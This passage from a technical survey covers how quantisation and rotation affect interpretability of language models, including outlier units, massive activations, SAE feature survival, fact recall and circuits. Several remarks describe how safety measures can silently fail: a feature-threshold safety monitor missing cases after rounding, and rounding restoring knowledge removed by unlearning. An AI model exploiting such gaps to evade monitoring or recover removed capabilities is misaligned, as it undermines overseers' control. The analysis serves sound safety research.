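Some recent methods make the codes readable. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), a codebook turns written reasoning into discrete tokens, and a separate decoder recovers text from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary English instead of a learned codebook. One language model describes an activation vector, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, the rebuilt vectors capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

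The descriptions can reveal information that is hard to obtain otherwise. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, another open language model, to identify when a book was written, a blogger's age group and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstructions kept improving as training continued, but after an early peak the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying how the model had solved maths problems. They suggest that details that helped with reconstruction had displaced details that would have helped a person. The descriptions also often contain false claims. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training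 made them vague.

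## Extreme units and the low-precision formats built around them

Codebooks change a network to make it easier to interpret, while low-precision formats reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Much of the design of these formats deals with a few extremely large values, and how engineers handle those values also affects whether a person can still interpret the other units.

### How one large value spoils the rounding

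A common 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and sets the step size so that 7 matches the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1. If the largest weight is 7, the step is 1, and every weight below 0.5 in size rounds to zero.

| Original weight | Rounded with step 0.1 | Rounded with step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0 |
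| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 |

Using a separate step for each small group of numbers confines an outlier's damage to its own group. This is harder for activations. If all the activations for a token share a step s, the hardware can do a layer's sums in whole numbers and multiply the total by s at the end. It can't do that if each unit has its own step, so the units usually share one, and a single extreme unit makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

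### Outlier dimensions

Researchers call each unit of a language model's residual stream a dimension. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few of these dimensions badly disrupted BERT-family models, although it changed less than 0.0001% of their weights.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, looked for such dimensions in models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a size of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. No model in the study had more than seven outlier dimensions.

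Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the proportion of layers affected by outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the proportion of tokens from 35% to 75%. But outliers increased smoothly as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell. Size is therefore probably only one of several causes.

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with only 0.1% for seven random dimensions. It also cut the average share of attention on the most attended token from about 40% to 20%.

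The remedy, also called LLM.int8(), splits each matrix multiplication in two. Dimensions containing a value above 6 stay in 16 bits, along with their weights. The rest, more than 99.9% of the values, use 8 bits, and the network adds the two results. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Weights in the model | Full precision | Plain 8-bit rounding | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.69 |
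| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.43 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With plain rounding, the largest model did worse than a model half its size. The smallest model also did badly, but giving each token its own quantisation step repaired most of the damage, lowering perplexity to 30.93. The same change repaired less of the damage in the largest model, where perplexity fell only to 16.49. This fits the explanation that outliers cause the damage, because most tokens in the largest model contain one.

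*QUIK* (2023) extended mixed precision to 4 bits. Each layer's outlier dimensions stay the same across datasets, so a small sample of text is enough to find them in advance.

Mixed precision leaves every unit in place, so a label for a unit still refers to the same unit. But only the largest units get the extra precision, so a person may want to interpret a unit that doesn't get it, such as one that responds weakly to a rare word.

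### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much larger values in far fewer places. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, up to four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer were this large. The largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. These large activations always appeared in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

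If that whole layer used a single 8-bit step size, the step would be 2,622/127, or about 20.6, and every activation smaller than 10.3 would round to zero. The hundredth largest activation was 10.6, so only about 100 of the 40,000 would remain nonzero. Using a separate step size for each token limits this loss to the few tokens with massive activations.

Massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues described, which are large for many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, and none was in the same place as a massive activation.

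Setting the four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Fixing them at their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%.

An activation can therefore be essential to a network while carrying almost no information about the input. Replacing these four activations with constants removes nearly all their mutual information with the text, yet the model works as before.

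Massive activations seem to play a role in attention. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the ones before it, so it must always attend to something. Massive activations mark a few tokens that can absorb the weight the head doesn't need elsewhere. Those tokens contribute nearly the same value every time, which acts as a constant added to the head's output. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with a learnable constant built into each head, it performed just as well and developed no massive activations.

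### Single decisive weights

Removing a single weight can stop some models from producing sensible text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that this could raise perplexity a thousandfold. They called such weights super weights and traced large activation outliers to them. Keeping those activations in high precision made simple rounding much more competitive with elaborate methods.

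In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment, and all five models they tried collapsed when they zeroed the published super weights. In OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663. But zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily critical.

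Training only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on a science test from 61% to about 26%, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised it to 64%. The largest weights are therefore a poor place to adjust what a model knows, since the rest of the network seems to depend on them staying fixed.

### How a massive activation forms

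Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how a decisive weight can produce a massive activation. In most current models, an MLP block multiplies two weighted sums of its input together. For the extreme dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, the block's output is roughly

λ (s · h)²

where h is the block's input for one token, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large because of a few unusually large weights. Doubling the match between h and s quadruples the output. An early block adds the massive activation to the residual stream, where it stays until a late block adds a matching negative value.

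The first token almost always matches s. It can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way whatever text follows. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so in other positions.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler trigger, a single unit in the input to one MLP block that controls whether a token develops massive activations. The unit's position is fixed for each model. It therefore has a clear function, even though the massive activations it switches on carry little information about the text.

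### Why single units, and can training avoid them?

None of this explains why the large values line up with single units, since no activation function acts on the residual stream's units separately. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this by measuring kurtosis in a model with 200 million weights. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate, and the model's was far above 3.

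Rotating the trained model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate hardly changed its performance. New models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers worked as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The network therefore doesn't need its large values to be in single units.

After ruling out other causes, they provisionally blamed Adam, a standard training method that scales the adjustments to each weight separately. This scaling treats single units differently from mixtures of units. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation. It introduces a version of Adam that scales the adjustments in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers. In a larger test from 2025, Park and colleagues replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a trillion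 tokens without the usual outliers, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos describe in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026).

McClendon and colleagues also found that chance determines which units become extreme. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds, had no overlap among their three largest units, so a label for one of these units can't carry over to another training run.

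The network's design matters too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 |

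Weight decay steadily shrinks weights during training, and normalisation rescales a token's activations to a standard overall size. Both changes to normalisation kept activations much smaller without making the model worse at predicting text.

*S2D* (2026) calls extreme activation sizes preventable artefacts of training. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers are useful because they rescale other activations. But its experiments also show that activations can stay much smaller, even with Adam, if the design includes another way to rescale them.

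These findings are consistent if the function is useful but the extreme values are only one way to perform it. Zeroing them breaks a trained model because the rest of the network has learned to depend on them. A new model can learn to do without them if it has another way to perform the function. In existing models, engineers have to deal with the outliers after training.

### Spreading an outlier by rotation

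Rotation-based quantisation mixes the units before rounding, so that no single unit stays extreme. It multiplies the activations x by an orthogonal matrix Q, one that preserves lengths and angles and whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. Multiplying the next weights W by Qᵀ cancels the rotation:

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

Suppose a token has the activations (7, 0.4) and the next unit has the weights (0.2, 1). The unit receives 7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.8. Quantising the activations to levels from −7 to 7, in steps of 1, rounds them to (7, 0), so the unit receives 1.4 instead.

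The simplest rotation of this kind uses a 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix, which replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

(7.4/√2, 6.6/√2) = (5.23, 4.67)

The same operation turns the weights into (0.85, −0.57), and the next unit still receives 1.8. Because the largest activation is now 5.23, the step falls to about 0.75, and the activations round to (5.23, 4.49). The next unit then receives about 1.90, so the error has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. Rotating the rounded activations back gives (6.87, 0.53), which keeps the small activation but adds a small error to the large one.

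Rotating d units with a Hadamard matrix spreads an outlier across all of them, so each rotated unit gets 1/√d of it. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used this rotation to run LLaMA2 models with weights, activations and stored attention data all in 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 3.32 to 3.79 for the 70-billion-weight model. A version of QUIK with every layer in 4 bits had a perplexity of 8.87 on the smaller model, even though it kept 256 outlier units in higher precision.

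All rotations leave the unrounded network's output unchanged, but some make rounding much less harmful than others. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA2-7B. After 4-bit rounding, the best scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on reasoning tests. They therefore trained the rotation and kept the original weights fixed. With a trained rotation, the 4-bit model averaged 64.0%, compared with 66.9% at full precision.

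Rotation can still fail when there are massive activations. If one of 4,096 units has an activation of 2,560 and the rest are below 1, the large activation contributes either 40 or −40 (2,560/64 in size) to each rotated unit. The rotated values therefore form two clusters near 40 and −40. The 4-bit step is about 5.7, so the small differences within each cluster disappear and most of the levels between the clusters go unused. *SignRot* (2026) flips signs to merge the two clusters, so the levels can cover the narrow range that the values occupy.

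### Which units stay readable

As with the scrambled AlexNet layer, rotation loses no information before rounding, but single units lose their original meaning. *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do* (2026), which tests rotation in networks that sharpen images, points out that values before and after a Hadamard transform don't correspond one to one, because each new value mixes many old ones.

The MLP units, however, still take their original values. Activation functions act on each unit separately, so QuaRot undoes the rotation before each MLP's activation function. It rotates the values again just before rounding them for the next multiplication. The activation function comes between the earlier weights and this second rotation, so the network has to perform the rotation while it runs instead of building it into those weights.

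Attention heads also undo the rotation of the residual stream. A head compares a query from one token with keys from that token and earlier ones to decide where to attend, then collects their values. These are the coordinates in which each quantity appears in QuaRot and in the version of SpinQuant that builds all its rotations into the weights:

| Activations | QuaRot | SpinQuant with built-in rotations only |
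|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotated | Rotated |
| MLP units | Original when computed, rotated before rounding | Original |
| Queries and keys | Original when computed, rotated after adding word positions | Original |
| Values | Rotated | Rotated |
| Attention weights between tokens | Original | Original |
| Next-token probabilities | Original | Original |

"Original" refers to the units' coordinates, since rounding elsewhere in the network can still change their values.

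This helps anyone who wants to interpret single units. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits among the MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B, and those units keep their original coordinates if researchers record them before QuaRot's second rotation. Rotating the residual stream loses less, apart from its extreme units. After rotation, the massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is no longer in dimension 1415, and a unit like Mao's switch becomes a direction across many units.

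An analyst who knows Q can recover the original coordinates by multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ. The recovery is exact before rounding, but after rounding it includes some error, so a silent unit may appear slightly active. The analyst can also multiply the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by Q and use them on the rotated stream.

Someone without Q can usually calculate it by comparing the rotated model with the original, if both are available in full precision. The rotation also applies to the vectors that represent the input tokens, and since there are normally many more tokens than units, these vectors give more than enough equations to solve for Q.

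Some newer formats mix fewer units at a time. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes rotating units in separate blocks of, for example, 16 or 32. Each rotated unit mixes only the units in its block, so an analyst can recover an original unit by inverting the rotation for that block alone. The disadvantage is that an outlier is spread across fewer units. In a block of 16, each unit still receives a quarter of the outlier's magnitude.

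## What 8-bit and 4-bit rounding does inside language models

Once outliers are handled, engineers can round a language model's weights to 4 bits and lose little accuracy. But researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether earlier findings about the model's units, features and circuits still hold after rounding, partly because they measured different things.

### Counting neurons

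Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of six models with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights. In each model's first, middle and last layers, they counted the dead MLP units, whose activations stay at or very near zero on every input tested. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of units were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The share of dead units changed just as little in the other models.

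However, the number of dead units might stay the same even if rounding did a lot of damage. A ReLU unit is dead if its total input is never above zero, so small errors in its weights will rarely make it active. Active units can change a great deal without affecting the count. Rounding Phi-2 to 8 bits cut its accuracy on film reviews by 17%, while the proportion of dead units in its first layer went from 21.51% to 21.52%.

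Singh and Sajjad also counted salient units, the ones that contribute most to the model's answers. They estimated every unit's contribution to each answer and kept those that scored above 80% of the highest score in the layer. These are the totals across the three layers, for a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
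| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

They suggest that rounding spreads the work over more units in small models and over fewer in large ones. Five models and one dataset are weak evidence for this, especially as Llama-2-7B doesn't fit the pattern. The count also depends on the strongest unit, because the cut-off is 80% of the top score. If the top score rises from 10 to 13, the cut-off rises from 8 to 10.4, and a unit that still scores 9 is no longer counted.

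The number of salient units can stay about the same while the units themselves change. Llama-2-7B has almost as many salient units at 8 bits as at 16, but the number in its first layer fell from 66 to 52, while the middle layer gained 11 and the last gained 2. So at least 14 units stopped being salient and at least 13 others became salient, and the true turnover could be much higher.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, identified the most active 1% of MLP units in each layer while a model recalled a fact, and compared these sets before and after rounding. At 4 bits the sets overlapped heavily, even for facts that the rounded model got wrong. At 2 bits the two sets shared only about 10% of their combined units, so fewer than one in five of the original top units were still in the top 1%. This is better evidence than any count of active units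 that 4-bit rounding leaves the strongest units in their original roles, though the comparison didn't cover the other 99%.

### Following individual features

Duan studied sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of units, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding correlated above 0.9. The test used 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for Gemma-2-2B and 200,000 for Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller.

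| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B features surviving | Change in perplexity | Pythia-70M features surviving | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

Duan calls a feature degraded if its correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Most features that fail the test at 6 bits are only degraded. In Gemma, 48.7% of features were degraded at 6 bits and none were damaged, but at 4 bits, 54.7% were damaged.

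The survival rate is sensitive to the threshold. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so about half its features pass at 0.9 and noticeably fewer would pass at 0.92. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive with a threshold of 0.8, and 44% with a threshold of 0.95. The downward trend doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is a more stable result than "half the features survive".

To see what a correlation of 0.9 means, suppose rounding adds random noise to a feature's activations. If the noise has standard deviation σₙ and the original activations have standard deviation σ, the correlation between old and new is

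r = 1 / √(1 + σₙ²/σ²)

The correlation stays above 0.9 as long as the noise's standard deviation is less than about 48% of the feature's. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.96 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.80 for one with a standard deviation of 0.4, so only the first feature stays above 0.9.

As expected, weak features disappear first. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activations, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Duan also trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a feature would survive from its peak activation, average activation, rarity and peak-to-average ratio before rounding. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, it ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time for Gemma and 92% for Pythia. An analyst could use this to guess which features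 are at risk before rounding a language model. Pruning also puts many of the same features at risk.

Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for the other statistics. But Duan tested only the 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features that activate on more than one token in a thousand. The excluded features could easily include one for a dangerous but rarely discussed subject.

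Correlation also ignores scale. If rounding halved all of a feature's activations, their correlation with the originals would still be 1. A safety monitor that alerts when the feature exceeds 5 would then miss every case where it used to peak at 8, even though the feature would count as surviving under the correlation measure.

The share of features that survive also depends heavily on the layer. At 6 bits, Pythia kept 62.4% of its features at layer 4, where Duan took the main measurements, but 99.95% at layer 2. Later layers receive the errors of all the earlier ones, so an SAE near the start of a network may keep working at a precision too low for one near the end.

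### An unusually high perplexity

Gemma's high perplexity before rounding weakens the paper's most striking claim, that perplexity improved at 7 bits while nearly a fifth of the model's features fell below the threshold. Gemma started at 458, roughly equivalent to choosing between 458 equally likely tokens, while Pythia-70M scored 68 on the same text.

Duan attributes the high figure to cutting the text into blocks of 256 tokens, compared with 512 for Pythia, so that the model keeps losing its context. In a second test with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, Gemma's perplexity fell to 46, which is still very high. LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 in the QuaRot experiments. It is a larger model with a different vocabulary, but those differences hardly account for such a gap. Something in the set-up may have been wrong, such as a missing start-of-text marker.

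A model in this state is a poor test of whether rounding is harmless, because a disturbance could improve bad predictions by accident. The improvement at 7 bits appeared in all five text samples Duan checked, which rules out a lucky choice of text but not a fault in the set-up, since a fault would affect every sample. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% when measured with blocks but fell by about 3.5% with the sliding window. A fault could also have affected the survival rates, since the activations came from the same kind of text blocks.

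The Pythia results don't have this problem, and they support a milder version of the claim. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of features fell below the threshold.

Perplexity also misses some changes in behaviour. It depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the text, so gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Duan compared Gemma's raw output scores before and after rounding and found an average squared change of 0.62 at 7 bits, against 0.18 at 8. The 7-bit model therefore behaved less like the original than the 8-bit model did, despite its better perplexity. Part of what perplexity missed was behavioural loss, which Helcig and colleagues' stricter tests might have detected because they compare whole probability distributions.

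### Why an SAE can look unharmed at 4 bits

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reached a much more favourable conclusion after testing two newer Google models, the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights. It measured how much of the variation in the residual stream the models' published SAEs failed to reconstruct.

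| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42% | 0.41% | 0.44% |

The post presents this as a reason for optimism about using existing SAEs on compressed models, but it acknowledges that good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE identifies the right features.

Different rounding methods could explain some of the difference from Duan's results. Duan used evenly spaced levels and a single step size for all the weights feeding one output. The Gemma 3 study used NF4, a 4-bit format that puts more of its levels near zero, where most weights lie, and sets the scale separately for each small block of weights. NF4 appears to have done less harm. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 2.0% and 2.7% in the two Gemma 3 models, compared with a 6.2% rise calculated from Duan's figures for 4-bit Gemma-2-2B.

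The choice of layer probably explains little, because all three SAEs read a layer roughly halfway through the model. But the models differ in size and generation, and no experiment has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the format.

But the studies differ most in what they measured. The Gemma 3 study compared the SAE's reconstruction with the rounded model's activation vectors. This shows whether the SAE can describe the new vector, but not whether the description has changed. Suppose a vector used to consist of 0.9 of a "dog" feature and none of a "wolf" feature, and rounding turns it into 0.5 of each. The SAE can reconstruct both vectors with zero error, but a person reading the features would get two different accounts of the same text.

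The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. In one check, the change caused by rounding was 1.10 to 1.87 times as large as the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. If the features had kept their old activations, all of that change would have been added to the error, typically at least doubling it. The error barely changed, so the features' activations must have shifted to follow the new vectors. The check can't show whether many features shifted slightly or some shifted enough to fall below Duan's threshold.

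The strongest features and the most extreme units also account for most of the total variance, so weak features can change completely without affecting it much. This is more of a concern when the error is as low as 0.35%. If a few extreme units supplied 99% of the variance, for example, an overall error of 0.35% could mean an error of 35% in everything else.

The two studies are compatible because an SAE can reconstruct a 4-bit model's activations well even if many of the SAE's weaker features no longer track what they did before quantisation. Running Duan's test on the Gemma 3 models in NF4 would show how many features change this way, without new training.

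### Which facts a model forgets

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models recall facts after their weights are rounded. It used 9,696 questions on 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, and three rounding methods. The first is the simple rounding in the software library bitsandbytes. The second, GPTQ, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate as it rounds. The third, AWQ, protects the weights that matter most given typical activations.

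| Model | Original | 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 25.2% | 70.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 71.8% |

(The paper's results label the GPTQ version of Llama3-8B as 8-bit, but its list of models gives it as 4-bit.)

Rounding to 8 bits lowers scores by almost nothing, and rounding to 4 bits usually lowers them by 2 to 6 percentage points. The one exception is the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which lost far more on one set of factual questions when GPTQ rounded it to 4 bits. The model probably still has the knowledge, because it scored 32.2% on a second set of factual questions, compared with 35.2% for the original. The large loss seems more likely to come from a fault specific to the first test, perhaps in the form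 of the answers.

Wang and colleagues' figures barely support their conclusion that rounding harms smaller models more than larger ones in the same family. Excluding the collapsed model, the 4-bit versions lost 2.5 to 3.2 points at 7 billion weights and 2.5 to 2.8 points at 14 billion.

The kind of fact matters much more than the size of the model. Qwen2.5-7B named every capital city correctly at every precision, but its accuracy at naming people's mothers started at 39% and fell to 32–34% at 4 bits. Facts a model barely knows are the easiest to lose, much like the weak features in Duan's experiment, and averaging over all kinds of fact hides this.

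To find where the loss occurs, they estimated how much each MLP unit raised the probability of the correct answer. They used the score of the 300th most helpful unit in the original Qwen2.5-7B as a threshold. Fewer units exceeded it in the rounded versions, and the drop was mainly in the last layers. In Llama3-8B, the layers' combined contributions fell in the middle-to-late layers but rose in the final ones. The contributions of units that a researcher has linked to a fact are therefore likely to change after rounding, and the changes may differ between models.

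### Degraded signals and collapsed computations

At 2 bits, models usually stop working altogether. Zhou and colleagues concluded that this is a different kind of failure from the one at 4 bits, rather than a more severe version of it. They call the 4-bit failure signal degradation and the 2-bit failure computation collapse.

Of 7,777 facts that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly at full precision, the 4-bit version got 2,116 wrong, about 27%. In three other models, the share was about 12%. When the 4-bit model was wrong, the right answer had usually slipped only a few places down its list of likely next words. In the 2-bit model, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the".

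When a sentence names a person or place, language models retrieve much of their stored information about it at the last token of the name. Zhou and colleagues copied the full-precision model's activations at that token, in an early layer, into the 4-bit and 2-bit versions. This often restored the right answer in the 4-bit model, so the rest of its mechanism must still have been working. It didn't help the 2-bit model, whose later layers couldn't use the full-precision activations.

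Damage at 2 bits also starts in the first layer. Rounding only that layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 2 bits, with everything else at full precision, reduced accuracy from 100% to 65% on the facts that the 4-bit model had kept. Rounding the first two layers reduced it to 42%.

Signal degradation can be partly repaired. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the first two layers in 8 bits recovered 68% of the lost facts, and amplifying the output of the most confident layer raised this to 75%. These percentages cover only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, so they don't measure whether the amplification introduces errors into answers that were previously correct.

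For interpretability, whether a signal has degraded or collapsed matters more than the number of bits. If it has degraded, an explanation of where the model stores a fact and how it retrieves it should still apply, with weaker effects. After a collapse, the mechanism that the explanation described no longer works.

This finding and Duan's less reassuring 12.4% survival rate at 4 bits concern different parts of the activations. Zhou and colleagues compared the 50 strongest directions in each layer, which hold more than 90% of the variation, and found them well preserved at 4 bits. They left out the rest as noise, but it could contain many weak SAE features.

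### When explanation maps move

The LIME maps in the opening section left unclear how much of the change in EfficientNet-B0 came from rounding and how much from LIME's own randomness. Rabbi and colleagues also made maps with Grad-CAM, which is not random. For EfficientNet-B0, the correlation with the original Grad-CAM maps was 0.67 at 8 bits and 0.59 at 4 bits. So rounding did change the maps, but much less than LIME suggested.

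Two methods can give different results for the same network without either being wrong. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, while LIME measures how the output responds when parts of the image change. For MobileNetV2 at 8 bits, the correlation was 0.81 with Grad-CAM and 0.38 with LIME. Someone who checked only the Grad-CAM maps would think that rounding had little effect.

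The average also hides the cases where an explanation is most needed. Rabbi and colleagues looked at images that the original network classified correctly and the rounded one got wrong. On these, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was negative for every network, as low as −0.63, and the most important regions hardly overlapped. They conclude that rounding causes mistakes by shifting the network's attention to a different part of the image. Some of this difference may simply come from comparing maps for different classes. The networks had only two classes to choose from, such as pizza and steak. If each map explains the class its own network predicted, a changed prediction means comparing a map for pizza with a map for steak, and those would differ even without rounding.

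### Damage that doesn't reach the output

A network can also lose part of a mechanism with little change in its answers, because other parts compensate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage other parts compensate for, and whether this depends on model size.

They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The margin is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. A group of attention heads, which they call retrieval heads, raises the score for Mary. Another group, the copy-suppression heads, lowers it again. If the retrieval heads weaken, the copy-suppression heads have less to act on and subtract less, which makes up for part of the loss. Other heads and MLP blocks adjust as well. In symbols,

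H = D − R − B − N

where D is the contribution that the damaged heads lose and H is the drop in the final margin. R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net response of all the other components, and N is a usually small correction for normalisation.

Rounding ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately crude settings, reduced the heads' margin by 1.70 points but the output's margin by only 0.54. Other parts of the model offset the remaining 1.16 points. Testing only the output would therefore underestimate the change in the circuit by a factor of about three.

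Larger models absorb less of the damage from rounding. With more careful 4-bit rounding of the retrieval heads, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily in between. One reason is that copy-suppression heads normally remove about 25% of the margin in the small model and about 5% in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release.

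The experiment is narrower than the title, which suggests that compression hurts larger models more. It covers one circuit and rounds only the retrieval heads, whereas rounding a whole model would also damage the heads that compensate. It also compares models after a similar amount of damage, but the same rounding may damage some models less than others. Gupta and colleagues aimed for a loss of 0.5 points in every model, but 4-bit rounding never caused that much loss in Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-2.8B, however many retrieval heads they rounded. A large model could therefore compensate for a smaller share of its damage and still lose less overall than a small one.

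Unchanged behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has survived in a small model, though it may be somewhat better evidence in a large one, at least for this circuit.

### Small changes that rounding erases

Rounding can also undo deliberate changes to a model, such as those made by unlearning. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model forget something, like a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. It usually changes each weight very little, to avoid harming the model's other abilities.

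Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43. Both values round to 0.4, so unlearning doesn't change that weight in the 4-bit model. Rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses a rounding threshold. Moving a weight from 0.449 to 0.451 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, which is 50 times the intended change.

If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, a change of size d alters its rounded value with probability d/s, where s is the step. A change of 0.0001 with a step of 0.1 therefore alters about one weight in a thousand. In a unit with 4,096 incoming weights, about 4,092 would round to the same value as before, and the other four would jump by a full step. The total change is the same on average, but the unlearning relied on thousands of tiny coordinated adjustments. Four large jumps in arbitrary places reproduce their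 effect poorly, especially on top of the rounding errors in all the other weights. After rounding, the original and unlearned models can be almost identical.

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, as a case where rounding unintentionally restored unlearned knowledge. The same arithmetic applies to any other small edit, including a researcher's correction of a fault found through interpretability.

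### Searching for circuits at low precision

Rounding interferes with interpretability research when researchers use it to save time. ACDC, a standard method for finding circuits, replaces the activation carried by one connection at a time and checks whether the model's output changes. If the output hardly changes, ACDC leaves that connection out of the circuit. There are many connections to test, so running the model in 8 bits would make the search much faster.

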